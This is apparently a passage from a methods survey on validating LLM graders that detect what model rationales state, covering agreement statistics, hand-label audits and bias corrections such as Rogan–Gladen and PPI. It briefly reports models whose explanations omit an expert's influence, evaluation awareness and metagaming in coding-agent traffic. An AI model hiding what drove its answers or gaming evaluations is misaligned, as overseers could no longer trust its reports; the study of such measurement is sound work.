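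A kappa from a collection where 1% of rationales mention a test therefore can't be compared directly with a kappa from one where half of them do. It helps to report agreement on each label separately. If both graders flag *a* rationales, and *b* and *c* are the numbers flagged by only one or the other, their agreement on flags is

2a / (2a + b + c)

This measure is zero for the two graders whose flags never overlap and 50% for the pair with five flags in common. For the vets, agreement on passing was 94% and agreement on failing was 22%. Publishing the four counts is even better, because readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

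### What a second grader can establish

If two graders apply the same standard to the same text and disagree on 20% of rationales, one of them is wrong each time. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one grader is wrong on 10% or more. The disagreement rate doesn't show which one. In the study of evaluation awareness in six open-weight models, hand-checking showed that the looser grader was usually wrong when the graders disagreed.

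Agreement puts no such limit on the errors, since both graders could make the same ones. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* notes that agreement between raters is often called reliability, while agreement with a gold standard is called validity. A second grader can test reliability, but checking that the labels are right requires something else, usually human labels.

Language models do share errors, even across companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families a task in which they had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority label counted as correct. The number of independent votes that *k* graders are worth is approximately

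k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two graders. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. However many similar models the panel included, it could never exceed 1/φ, or 2.6. With the same correlation, a panel of three like Young's would be worth about 1.7.

When all nine models gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent graders with the same individual accuracy would have been right almost every time they all agreed. Overall, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so these accuracies probably understate how well models detect a plain statement. But the models' errors were about as strongly correlated on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

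*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same weakness in graders that mark answers against a set of criteria. No panel clearly beat its most accurate member on any of the seven sets of graded answers. The study also examined 83 high-confidence errors by Jev, a cheaper type of grader. On 82 of them, the median verdict of three stronger language models was the same wrong answer.

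### Three models with the same bias

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, tested graders on a task closer to judging a rationale. The graders read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions and classified the cause of each student's error. The options included a wrong mathematical idea (a "conceptual gap"), a slip in carrying out the right method, and not enough information to tell. Two researchers labelled the excerpts independently, with an agreement of 0.588 by kappa, and then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

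Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed with one another much more than with the human labelers. Kappa was 0.755 to 0.781 between pairs of models and 0.524 to 0.597 between each model and the settled human labels. A majority vote of the three models had a kappa of 0.568 with those labels, lower than the best single model.

All three models tended to diagnose conceptual gaps. The researchers marked 21 of the 100 excerpts as having too little information for a diagnosis, while each model marked only 9 or 10. In one excerpt, the transcript became unclear after a student had correctly worked out two steps of a division, and all three models still diagnosed a conceptual gap.

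The human labels are also uncertain, because the researchers had disagreed with each other about as much as each model disagreed with the final labels. The sample was small and deliberately included many difficult cases. Still, graders that infer a cause from too little evidence would be a serious problem for a lower bound. If they also read awareness of a test into vague remarks, they would produce the same false flags, and their agreement would make an inflated count look well supported.

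### Agreement on answers but not on reasons

Graders can agree closely on an easy question about a text and still disagree on a harder one. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 two questions about solutions to mathematics problems in eleven languages. The first was whether the answer was correct, and the second was whether the model that wrote the solution had noticed a necessary part of the problem and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers judged 179 of the same solutions. Kappa between Sonnet and the speakers was 0.932 on the first question but only 0.093 on the second.

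The low kappa here isn't due to a rare label. On the 142 solutions the speakers had marked wrong, Sonnet and the speakers agreed on the noticed-and-dropped label 50.7% of the time, compared with 45.7% expected by chance.

To check whether the distinction was too vague to apply, Beesetty had a second speaker of each language label the 142 solutions again. The two sets of human labels agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 solutions that both people labeled clearly. Beesetty then gave the same Sonnet model the human instructions, which had a narrower definition, a worked example and a yes/no question. Its kappa with the second group of speakers rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 solutions it classified. Most of the disagreement therefore came from the original prompt rather than the model.

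A second model with that prompt would not have exposed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed more with Sonnet (κ = 0.333) than with either group of speakers (0.064 and 0.090). A grader from a different model family isn't an independent check if both models follow the same flawed instructions. The speakers also worked from the same definition and example, which may explain part of their agreement.

Beesetty read the items with the most disagreement and found an error in the test. Two problems depended on some puppies having spots, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left the spots out, so models that solved the translated text correctly got a different answer from the official one. Sonnet labelled 27 of the 32 affected solutions as noticed-and-dropped, while the two groups of speakers labelled 4 and 8 that way. The disagreement came partly from the questions, which a single kappa for the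 whole sample would not have shown.

Detecting a mention of the professor is like checking whether an answer is correct, because the evidence is usually in the text. Deciding whether the professor's opinion served as a reason is more like the noticed-and-dropped judgement. Researchers who validate a grader on detecting mentions therefore still need to validate it on identifying reasons.

### Auditing agreements and disagreements separately

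*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is a good example of how to combine graders. Moon tested whether language models decline to answer when their chance of being right is below a stated threshold. A grader based on Alibaba's Qwen3 labelled each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention.

To check these labels, Moon had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, grade about 3,300 of the replies. It agreed with Qwen on 97.5% of them about whether the model had abstained. A rule-based grader, which looked for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence, agreed on 93.8%. Moon then labelled 300 replies without knowing which model had written them or what the graders had decided. A Claude model labelled the same replies separately, and Moon reviewed the eight cases where the two sets of labels differed.

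Of the 300 replies, 240 were a random sample from one version of the prompt. The other 60 were replies on which Qwen and the rule-based grader had disagreed.

| Grader | Correct on the random sample | Correct on the disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Rule-based | 83.8% | 10.0% |

The disagreements are an efficient way to learn which grader to trust when the two conflict. Only the random sample can reveal errors that Qwen and the rule-based grader share, because those errors never appear as disagreements. Moon kept the two samples' results separate. Disagreements make up a far larger share of the 300 than of all replies, so pooling the samples would have put the rule-based grader's accuracy at 69%, well below its 83.8% on typical replies.

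Moon also repeated the main tests with the rule-based grader's labels, and all but two gave the same result. Both exceptions compared the models' decisions to abstain with the models' own assessments of what they knew. The rule counted only abstentions declared at the start of a reply, while Qwen also counted implied ones, much as Young's graders differed over mentions and reasons. Many replies only implied an abstention, and the rule found almost none for three of the four model families.

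### When to report a range

Young recommends running at least two graders and reporting a range, such as 69.7–82.6%, instead of a single rate. A range makes sense when the graders apply the same standard and hand-checking hasn't shown one to be better. If hand-checking shows that one is mostly wrong, researchers should fix or discard it, since its rate would only widen the range.

When graders apply different standards, reporting each rate under its own name is more informative than giving a range. For the professor hint, the pipeline found a mention in 97.3% of cases, and Sonnet found that the hint served as a reason in 53.9%. These rates measure different things, so they aren't upper and lower bounds on a single true rate.

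The distinction matters when researchers use a verbalization rate to correct another count, because the rate and the count must use the same standard. Suppose a study finds that 10% of rationales mention a professor's opinion. Dividing by the mention rate implies that the model used the opinion in about 10.3% of cases. Dividing by the reason rate gives 18.6%, which would be a mistake because the study counted mentions.

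Researchers who claim that models often acknowledge hints should use the lowest credible rate in the range, and those who claim that models rarely do should use the highest. Researchers comparing models should check whether the order is the same with each grader. Qwen3.5-27B scores higher than OLMo-3.1-32B with the pipeline but lower with Sonnet, so Young's data can't support a general claim that either model acknowledges hints more often.

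The range between two graders' rates also understates how much they disagree about individual rationales. The pipeline and Sonnet agreed in accepting 62.7% of the 10,276 rationales, and at least one of them accepted 89.6%. Even this wider range doesn't account for errors that both graders make, and Young had no human labels to identify them.

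## Checking a grader by reading its labels by hand

Young could measure how far the graders disagreed but couldn't tell which was right, because no person had read the rationales and decided what each one said. Reading them by hand can settle that, as far as human judgement can. The choice of rationales determines what the person can measure. To find what the grader missed, the person has to read unflagged rationales as well as flagged ones, though there are more of them and they are less interesting.

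### Flagged and unflagged rationales

Suppose a grader labels 1,000 rationales and flags 100 as stating the factor. A person reads all 100 and finds that 90 do. The grader's precision is 90%, and at least 9% of the collection states the factor. Reading the flagged rationales establishes this lower bound but gives no information about the other 900.

The person then reads 200 of those 900, chosen at random, and finds 6 that state the factor after all. That is 3%, and 3% of 900 is 27. So about 117 rationales state the factor, and

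sensitivity = 90 / (90 + 27) = 77%

The weak point is the estimate of 27, which the person extrapolated from six cases. The 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 200 is about 1.4% to 6.4%.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unflagged rationales that state the factor | 1.4% | 3% | 6.4% |
| Statements missed among the 900 | 12 | 27 | 58 |
| Statements in the whole collection | 102 | 117 | 148 |
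| Sensitivity | 88% | 77% | 61% |

The grader was right on 95% of the 300 rationales the person read, even though it may be missing a quarter of the statements it should flag. A single agreement figure, like the 97% on 186 descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations, doesn't show how many of the errors are misses and how many are false flags.

### Searching for missed mentions

When misses are rare, reading a random sample of labels will usually turn up none. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, searched for them instead. The study gave four small open-weight models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying an expert had concluded that a certain wrong option was correct. In the three main models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The model was then asked in a separate prompt why it had chosen that option,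 so the rationales here are explanations written after the answer, not chains of thought. They were cut off at 48 tokens.

The detector was a set of five word patterns. It flagged 41 explanations from the main model, Qwen3-1.7B. Eftekharizadeh read them all and accepted 35, a precision of 85%. The other six came from a group of questions that were themselves about a specialist.

Eftekharizadeh then ran three searches on the unflagged explanations and read every candidate they found. The first used 44 terms that might refer to the expert. The second looked for attributions that avoided the detector's own nouns, and the third looked for any person or act of speaking in the rest. Across all 8,464 explanations from the four models, the searches found eight genuine mentions that the detector had missed. Seven were missed only because the 48-token limit cut the sentence off just before the word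 that would have triggered the detector.

After these corrections, the mention rate was below 2% in three models and 6.4% in the fourth, Qwen3-8B, for a total of 211 mentions. The detector had therefore caught about 96% of the mentions that Eftekharizadeh could find. A random read of 200 unflagged explanations would have had about an 80% chance of finding none of the eight mentions the detector missed. Even if the read had found none, the detector could still have missed up to about 120.

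The searches have no margin of error, so nobody knows how many mentions were worded in a way that all three searches missed. Reading a random sample of the explanations that no search matched would have put a limit on that number. The explanations were also cut off after 48 tokens, so the rates describe only their openings, and longer explanations might name the expert more often.

Eftekharizadeh did these checks because the argument needs an upper bound on mentions. The expert's opinion changes the answer, but the explanation hardly ever credits it, so Eftekharizadeh investigates whether the computation that writes the explanation uses the opinion without naming it. If explanations often named the expert, there would be few omissions to investigate. Reading the flagged cases only lowered the main model's count of mentions, from 41 to 35, which made omissions look more common. The searches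 could have raised the count, and in that model they added two.

The explanations' silence about the expert's opinion was hard to interpret. In the three main models, Eftekharizadeh could accurately recover from the activations which option the expert had named. But editing that information barely changed the model's predictions for the first word of the explanation. The largest effect was 0.28% of the effect of naming a different option in the prompt, and an edit fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of it. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but its edits were several times larger than the control edits. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the opinion is "not established", since the opinion could have acted by a route the tests didn't cover.

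The mention rate also includes explanations from cases where the model resisted the expert's advice. Qwen3-8B named the expert in 16.7% of those explanations and in 3.1% of those where it had followed the advice, so its overall rate of 6.4% overstates how often it mentioned an expert whose advice it had used.

### A doubtful lower bound

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) inferred the direction of their grader's errors from a sample of 100. Their experiments tested whether models notice impossible statistics. In one scenario, four sources in a workplace chat disagree about a company's customer retention. One, an analyst, reports 75% with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97–75.03%, based on 2,400 accounts. A correct interval for that sample would be about 73–77%.

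When shown this claim alone and asked for a statistical review, every model identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the chat, the models mostly accepted the analyst's number without questioning it. Averaged over three scenarios, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Some models expressed doubts and then ignored them. Claude Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" in its chain of thought and still gave 75% as its own estimate.

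A grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled each chain of thought by whether it questioned the analyst. For the impossible statistics, it flagged 12–29% of chains in the retention scenario, depending on the model, and 0.6–6.3% in the other two scenarios. To check the grader, one of the researchers labelled 100 chains drawn at random from the whole experiment, without seeing the grader's labels.

| | Human: questions the analyst | Human: doesn't | Total |
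|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: questions the analyst** | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| **Grader: doesn't** | 11 | 68 | 79 |
| **Total** | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Pradhan and Goley point to the 11 cases that only the human flagged, many of them soft or subtle doubts. They infer that the grader is conservative and that their published rates are therefore "likely a lower bound".

The table doesn't support calling the grader conservative. A conservative grader should raise few flags that a person rejects, but the human rejected 8 of this grader's 21 flags, a precision of 62%. The 11 misses and 8 false flags nearly cancel. If the two kinds of error were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 65% of the time. Judging by this sample, the human rate could be anywhere from about 5 points below the grader's to 11 points above it.

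The sample also came from the wrong population, because it covered every version of the task, including those with valid statistics or none, while the published rates cover only versions with impossible statistics. If the human labels are correct, the grader wrongly flagged 8 of the 76 chains that expressed no doubt. At that error rate it would flag at least 10.5% of any collection, yet every published rate outside the retention scenario is 6.3% or lower. False flags must have been much rarer there, and misses may have been too. At the sample's error rates, the grader would flag too many chains overall unless more than about 19% expressed a doubt, in which case it would flag too few.

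A ceiling also matters more to the paper's argument than a lower bound, because the claim is that models *rarely* question in the chat what they readily detect in isolation. The table gives a rough ceiling. The grader caught 13 of the human's 24 cases, a sensitivity of 54%, with a 95% interval of about 35–72%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest flagged rate, 29.4%. Dividing that rate by the 54% sensitivity gives a ceiling of 54%, and dividing by 35%, the low end of the interval, gives 84%. For Opus 4.5, with a flagged rate of 15.4%, the ceilings are 28% and 44%. Even the higher ceilings are below the 100% detection rate that both models achieved in isolation, so the contrast still holds in this scenario, provided the grader's sensitivity there is similar to its sensitivity in the sample.

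Pradhan and Goley's other check is a better example of evidence for a lower bound. A different grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled whether each isolated review had identified the specific flaw. Its labels differed from the human's on 5 of 100 reviews, and in all five the human gave credit and the grader did not. The grader gave no credit on any of the 56 reviews where the human withheld it, so its rates are probably a little low. With only 56 such reviews, though, its false-credit rate could still be as high as about 5%, which matters for the marketing scenario, where several models scored between 0% and 7%.

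### How many clean reads rule out a rate

Sometimes a person reads a batch of rationales and finds no statement of the factor at all. If a share *r* of the collection states it, and the reader notices a share *q* of the statements, the chance of finding none in *n* random reads is

(1 − r·q)^n

When this falls below 5%, the reader can rule out a rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence. The required n is approximately 3/(r·q).

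| Rate to rule out | Reader notices every statement | Reader notices 80% | Reader notices 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) made the same calculation for a related task in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They used language models to search AI agents' transcripts for flaws in the tests, such as an answer that the agent could look up. To rule out a flaw rate of 5%, they planned on about 75 transcripts in which human readers found no flaw, assuming that people notice 80% of flaws, or about 120 in which a grader that notices half of flaws found none.

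The calculation assumes the cases are independent. Rationales that answer the same question tend to resemble one another, so 75 rationales drawn from ten questions give less information than 75 independent ones.

In the worked example, finding no statements in the 200 unflagged rationales would have ruled out a miss rate above 1.5%, or about 13 missed statements. That would be a good result, because the grader had found 90. The same miss rate would be far too high in a large collection with few statements. OpenAI's hand-confirmed rate of metagaming in Codex traffic was about one conversation in 10,000. A reader would have to check about 30,000 unflagged conversations and find no metagaming to show that the misses don't outnumber the confirmed cases.

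Measuring sensitivity takes more work than ruling out a rate, because only rationales that state the factor count towards it. Mohl and colleagues suggest aiming for about 100 confirmed positives. If the true sensitivity is 85%, the interval would then reach down to about 78%. But if one transcript in ten is positive, finding 100 positives by random sampling means reading about 1,000 transcripts. Pradhan and Goley's random sample contained only 24 positives, which is why their grader's sensitivity is so uncertain.

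### Enriched samples

Researchers can save reading time by choosing more of the cases likely to be informative. Mohl and colleagues aimed to read 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, although flagged transcripts made up a much smaller share of most collections. Such a sample is *enriched*, so its raw percentages are misleading.

The worked example was itself enriched, since the person read all 100 flagged rationales but only 200 of the 900 unflagged ones. The raw labels give 90 caught and 6 missed, or a sensitivity of 94%. Correcting for the enrichment means weighting each rationale by the number it represents, which is 1 for a flagged rationale and 900/200, or 4.5, for an unflagged one. The 6 misses then count as 27, and the sensitivity is 77% again. Mohl and colleagues weighted their results this way.

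Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain because one more miss in the worked example would add 4.5 to the total. Even with enrichment, Mohl and colleagues struggled to reach 100 positives. One of their graders for broken tools had an estimated sensitivity of 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, show that an unweighted total can mean very little. They studied how a model judges whether the evidence supports an answer after reading a rationale for it. In the main experiments, the same model had written the rationale in an earlier call. They corrupted some of the rationales and had a person label 50 cases, chosen mainly to test particular failures. These labels concern whether the evidence supports the answer, not whether the rationale states a factor.

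| Kind of case | Number | Person agreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model rejected the output after the rationale was corrupted | 20 | 95% |
| Model still accepted it with a corrupted rationale | 10 | 10% |
| Original rationale | 10 | 90% |
| Harmless paraphrase | 10 | 80% |

Overall agreement was 74%, but this figure depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers chose. If they had swapped the sizes of the first two groups, it would have been 57% with the same model and reader. The 10% is the useful result because it locates the model's errors in one kind of case. Zhang and Wu rightly warn against reading the audit as an estimate of overall accuracy.

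A good design for rare mentions would combine enrichment with Eftekharizadeh's searches. Researchers would read every unflagged rationale that a wide search returns, then a random sample of the rest. The search would find most of the mentions the grader missed, and the sample would put an upper bound on how many the search overlooked.

### Blind readers and second readers

A person who knows that the grader flagged a rationale will look for a reason to agree. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding the grader's output and the result the researchers expect from the reader, and shuffling the cases. If a grader reports only the cases it flags, the guide also recommends sampling those it did not flag. Mixing the two groups helps with blinding, because someone who reads only flagged cases knows the grader's decision on each one.

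Readers who label blind can miss flaws when the text is long. Mohl and colleagues' readers worked without the graders during development but saw the graders' output in the final test. Some of the flaws would have been difficult or impossible for them to find unaided. Seeing the output probably made their labels more complete, but it may also have made them agree with the graders too readily. Researchers can get some of the benefits of both methods by having the reader label each case blind, then showing the reader the grader's evidence and recording any changes to the label. The blind labels show how far an independent reader agrees with the grader, and the changes show what the reader had overlooked.

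The number of readers a study needs depends on the label. Dubois and colleagues consider one careful person enough for an objective feature but want several for a subjective one. Whether an explanation mentions an expert is close to objective, so it matters little that Eftekharizadeh reports no second reader. But whether a chain of thought "questions" a source is a judgement about tone, so with only one reader, nobody can tell how many of Pradhan and Goley's 19 disagreements were the grader's mistakes and how many were the human's, or whether the two used different thresholds.

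Zhang and Wu had a second person label their 50 cases without seeing the model's verdict or which kind of case each one was. The two people agreed on 88% of the cases and disagreed on 12%, so if they were applying the same standard, at least one of them mislabeled at least 6%. Even a perfect grader would agree with that person's labels at most 94% of the time. Such labels may therefore be unable to confirm an accuracy above the mid-nineties.

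Readers' mistakes affect the estimate most when they occur in the unflagged rationales, because weighting multiplies them. If the person in the worked example noticed only 80% of the statements in the 200 unflagged rationales, the grader would have missed about 34 statements rather than 27, and its sensitivity would be 73% rather than 77%. If the person instead noticed every statement but also saw one in 1% of the rationales that had none, about two of the six misses they found would be false. The grader would then have missed about 18 statements, and its sensitivity would be 83%. A second person can check those six labels in a few minutes, but finding statements the first person overlooked would mean reading all 200 rationales again.

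Researchers can't fairly test a grader on the same labels they used to improve it. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues reviewed a grader's results on hand-labelled transcripts, refined one of its definitions to fix the problems they found, and compared it with the same labels again. The second comparison can confirm that the fix worked on those transcripts, but it will tend to overstate how accurate the grader is on new ones. Mohl and colleagues avoided this by freezing their graders before testing them on transcripts they had held back.

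Dubois and colleagues chose to hand-label 25% of their data, but list the right sample size as an open question. A fixed percentage is a poor guide, because uncertainty about the grader's accuracy depends mainly on how many cases of each kind a person reads. A quarter of 400 rationales might include only one that states a rare factor, while 1% of a million could include hundreds.

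## Correcting a reported rate for grader error

A hand-labelled sample shows how often a grader misses a statement of the factor and how often it flags one that isn't there. Researchers can use those two error rates to correct the flagged rate and estimate how many rationales state the factor.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The flagged rate is made up of the genuine statements that the grader catches and its false flags. Collecting the terms that contain the stated rate, *s*, gives

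flagged rate = s·(sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *s* gives

s = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978. The numerator subtracts the rate at which the grader would flag rationales if none of them stated the factor. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the result to account for statements the grader misses.

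Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98% flags 12% of rationales. The numerator is 0.10 and the denominator is 0.68, so the corrected rate is 14.7%. As a check, if 147 of 1,000 rationales state the factor, the grader correctly flags 103 of them and wrongly flags 17 of the other 853, for a total of 120 flags, or 12%.

The 14.7% still estimates only how often the model *stated* the factor. If the model writes down half of what it tracks, it tracked the factor in about 29% of cases, and correcting for grader error cannot identify the cases where it tracked the factor without stating it.

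Researchers who then divide by a verbalization rate have to treat both figures the same way. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and makes no false flags. It flags 10% of the rationales in one study and, in a hint experiment, 25% of the rationales where the model used the hint. Dividing the raw figures implies that the model tracked the factor in 40% of cases. Correcting both gives 12.5% divided by 31.25%, which is also 40%. Correcting only the first gives 50%, because it corrects for the grader's misses twice.

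### Uncertainty from the hand labels

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a sample. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the confidence interval. If the grader reads *n* rationales and flags a share *p*, and a person has labelled *m₁* rationales that state the factor and *m₀* that don't, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

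[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − s)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + s²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Only the first term shrinks when the grader reads more rationales.

Suppose the 12% comes from 5,000 rationales, and the error rates come from 50 hand-labelled rationales that state the factor and 150 that don't. Treating the error rates as exact gives a 95% interval of 13.4% to 16.0%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which accounts for uncertainty in the error rates and adjusts for small samples, runs from 10.0% to 18.9%. Having the grader read a million more rationales would only narrow it to about 10.2–18.6%. Researchers who want a lower bound should report the bottom of the interval, since the 14.7% could easily be too high.

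Lee and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two kinds of rationale. Here their rule gives about two rationales that don't state the factor for each one that does, because an error in specificity affects the 85% of the collection that doesn't state it.

They say that about 200 labels can bring the interval below ten percentage points for a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that flags 30% of cases. But their formula gives an interval of about 13 points with 100 labels of each kind, and getting below ten would take about 180 of each.

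### Prediction-powered estimates

Another method skips sensitivity and specificity. It measures how far the grader's rate is from the human rate on the hand-labelled cases, then adjusts the grader's overall rate by that amount:

estimate = grader's rate on everything − (grader's rate − human rate, on the labelled sample)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Suppose a person labels 200 of the 5,000 rationales, chosen at random, and finds that 28 (14%) state the factor. The grader flags 23 of the same 200 (11.5%), 20 of them correctly. The grader's rate on the sample is 2.5 points too low, so we add 2.5 points to its 12% rate on the whole collection, which gives an estimate of 14.5%.

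A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and uses the grader only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ·(grader's rate on everything − grader's rate on the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the grader's labels follow the human ones. If the grader is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate is the human rate. Here λ is about 0.8.

| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% margin |
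|---|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 14.0% | ±4.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 14.7% | ±4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered | 14.5% | ±3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 14.4% | ±3.2 points |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that if the labelled cases are a random sample of the collection, the prediction-powered estimate is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen's when samples are large. When they simulated a grader with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++, a prediction-powered method.

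They also compared the methods on real votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, using human labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++ and 76–96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen. A simple interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been at most 26 points wide. The graders in this test were so weak that they added little or nothing to the human labels.

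*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that the squared correlation between a grader's labels and the human labels should be at least 0.4, and that a grader below 0.2 is too poor to use. With a large collection, the squared correlation is roughly the share of the human estimate's variance that the grader removes. It is 0.57 in the example. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels to produce a corrected estimate, which is enough for the calculation to run sensibly but doesn't guarantee a useful interval.

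Rogan–Gladen works better than a fixed adjustment when researchers reuse old labels on a new collection, because the grader's net error depends on how many rationales state the factor. Suppose only 2% of the new rationales state it and the grader's error rates haven't changed. The grader in the example would flag 3.1% of them. Adding the old 2.5-point adjustment gives 5.6%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 2%. Lee and colleagues chose Rogan–Gladen for this reason, although it too fails if the grader's sensitivity or specificity changes.

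### A grader that misses four in five

The correction can be very large when the grader's sensitivity is low. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied both an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and the automatic check meant to catch its mistakes. In one batch of conversations, people found nine recurring problems, and the check had caught two of them. In another batch, of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the check marked none of the conversations as failures.

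With a sensitivity of 20% and perfect specificity, a flagged rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. But nobody had measured the specificity. If it were 95%, the same flagged rate would imply a true rate of 33%, and if it were 90%, the implied rate would be zero, because false flags alone would account for all the flags.

A flagged rate of zero is even harder to interpret. If the check's sensitivity were 20%, finding no flags in 100 conversations would limit the true rate to about 15%. But the check caught none of the 23 defects in that batch, so its sensitivity there may have been zero, in which case the absence of flags doesn't limit the true rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that flags nothing can't bound the true rate without separate human data.

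They also warn that their 20% and the 10% in this calculation have different units. The 20% is a share of recurring problems, and a problem counts as caught if the check flags it even once. The 10% is a share of turns or conversations. If a problem occurs in 50 conversations and the check flags one of them, it has caught 100% of the problems but only 2% of the affected conversations. The formula needs the share of affected conversations that the check flags, so the 50% is only a rough illustration.

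The same mistake is easy to make with the any-of-50 rule for Claude Opus 4.6. To correct the share of flagged transcripts, researchers would need error rates for whole transcripts, not for single descriptions.

In 125 of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check noted a suspected bug, so the check's low sensitivity wasn't mainly a failure to detect problems. The scoring form had no category for most of these problems, and the final pass-or-fail decision didn't use the scores. Anyone who finds that a grader has very low sensitivity should read its comments before replacing it, since the comments may mention statements that the scoring form had no place for.

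### Errors that cancel

A grader can be wrong about most of the rationales it flags and still report nearly the right rate. The number of correct flags equals precision times the number of flags, and also equals sensitivity times the number of true statements. Therefore

flagged rate / true rate = sensitivity / precision

Zaman and Srivastava report that their grader, which looked for mentions of a planted hint, had a precision of 36% and a recall (sensitivity) of 31% on 100 hand-labelled cases. Its flagged rate on that sample was therefore about 0.31/0.36, or 86%, of the true rate. The published figures imply these counts, with those for a second grader, GPT-4o, on the same cases:

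| | Main grader | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 5 | 4 |
| False flags | 9 | 1 |
| Missed mentions | 11 | 12 |
| Flagged rate | 14% | 5% |
| True rate | 16% | 16% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |

GPT-4o is the more accurate and more precise grader, but its raw rate is far too low because it made almost no false flags to offset its misses. Choosing a grader by accuracy can therefore make the reported rate worse. The main grader's errors are balanced, but nine of its 14 flags would be wrong, so it is no use for finding examples to read.

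Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, selected a grader by its net error for this reason. The grader had to decide whether a product or film that a model recommended was in a catalogue. On 201 hand-labelled items, the chosen grader wrongly accepted 8 and wrongly rejected 16. These errors partly cancelled, so its acceptance rate was only 4 points too low, while that of a common text-matching rule was 14.4 points too high. The two had similar scores on the usual summary measure, F1, which combines precision and sensitivity (0.90 and 0.86).

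Errors that cancel in one collection won't necessarily cancel in another. Zaman and Srivastava's main grader wrongly flagged 9 of the 84 rationales that didn't mention the hint (11%) as mentioning it. When the hint was in the metadata, the grader flagged 15 of Gemma's 2,927 switched answers (about 0.5%). Putting the sample's error rates into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected mention rate of about −50%, which is impossible, so one set of error rates can't correct the results for every kind of hint.

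### Negative rates and weak graders

A corrected rate can fall below zero by chance when the grader's error rates are estimated from few labels, even if those labels came from the right texts. Ravikumar had only three hand-labelled examples of films that weren't in the catalogue, so a single error would have moved the estimated specificity from 100% to 67%. Three of the four corrected rates for films came out below zero, and Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

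When a corrected rate is negative, researchers often replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a grader that judged whether items from two reviewers' reports were similar. The grader had a specificity of 96.8%, so any flagged rate below 3.2% became zero. But that specificity was estimated from only 94 cases, with three errors, and the actual false-flag rate could be from about 1% to 9%. If the false-flag rate is 1.1%, a flagged rate of 3% implies a true rate of about 2%. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty by randomly varying the sensitivity and specificity along with the sample of papers.

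The formula also becomes unreliable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches one, because it divides by that sum minus one. At 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the corrected rate by about 1.5 points. The same error moves it by 5.6 points at 20% and 98%, and by 20 points at 55% and 50%. If the sum is exactly one, the grader flags rationales equally often whether or not they state the factor, so the flagged rate contains no information about the true rate.

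### Equal rates that look different

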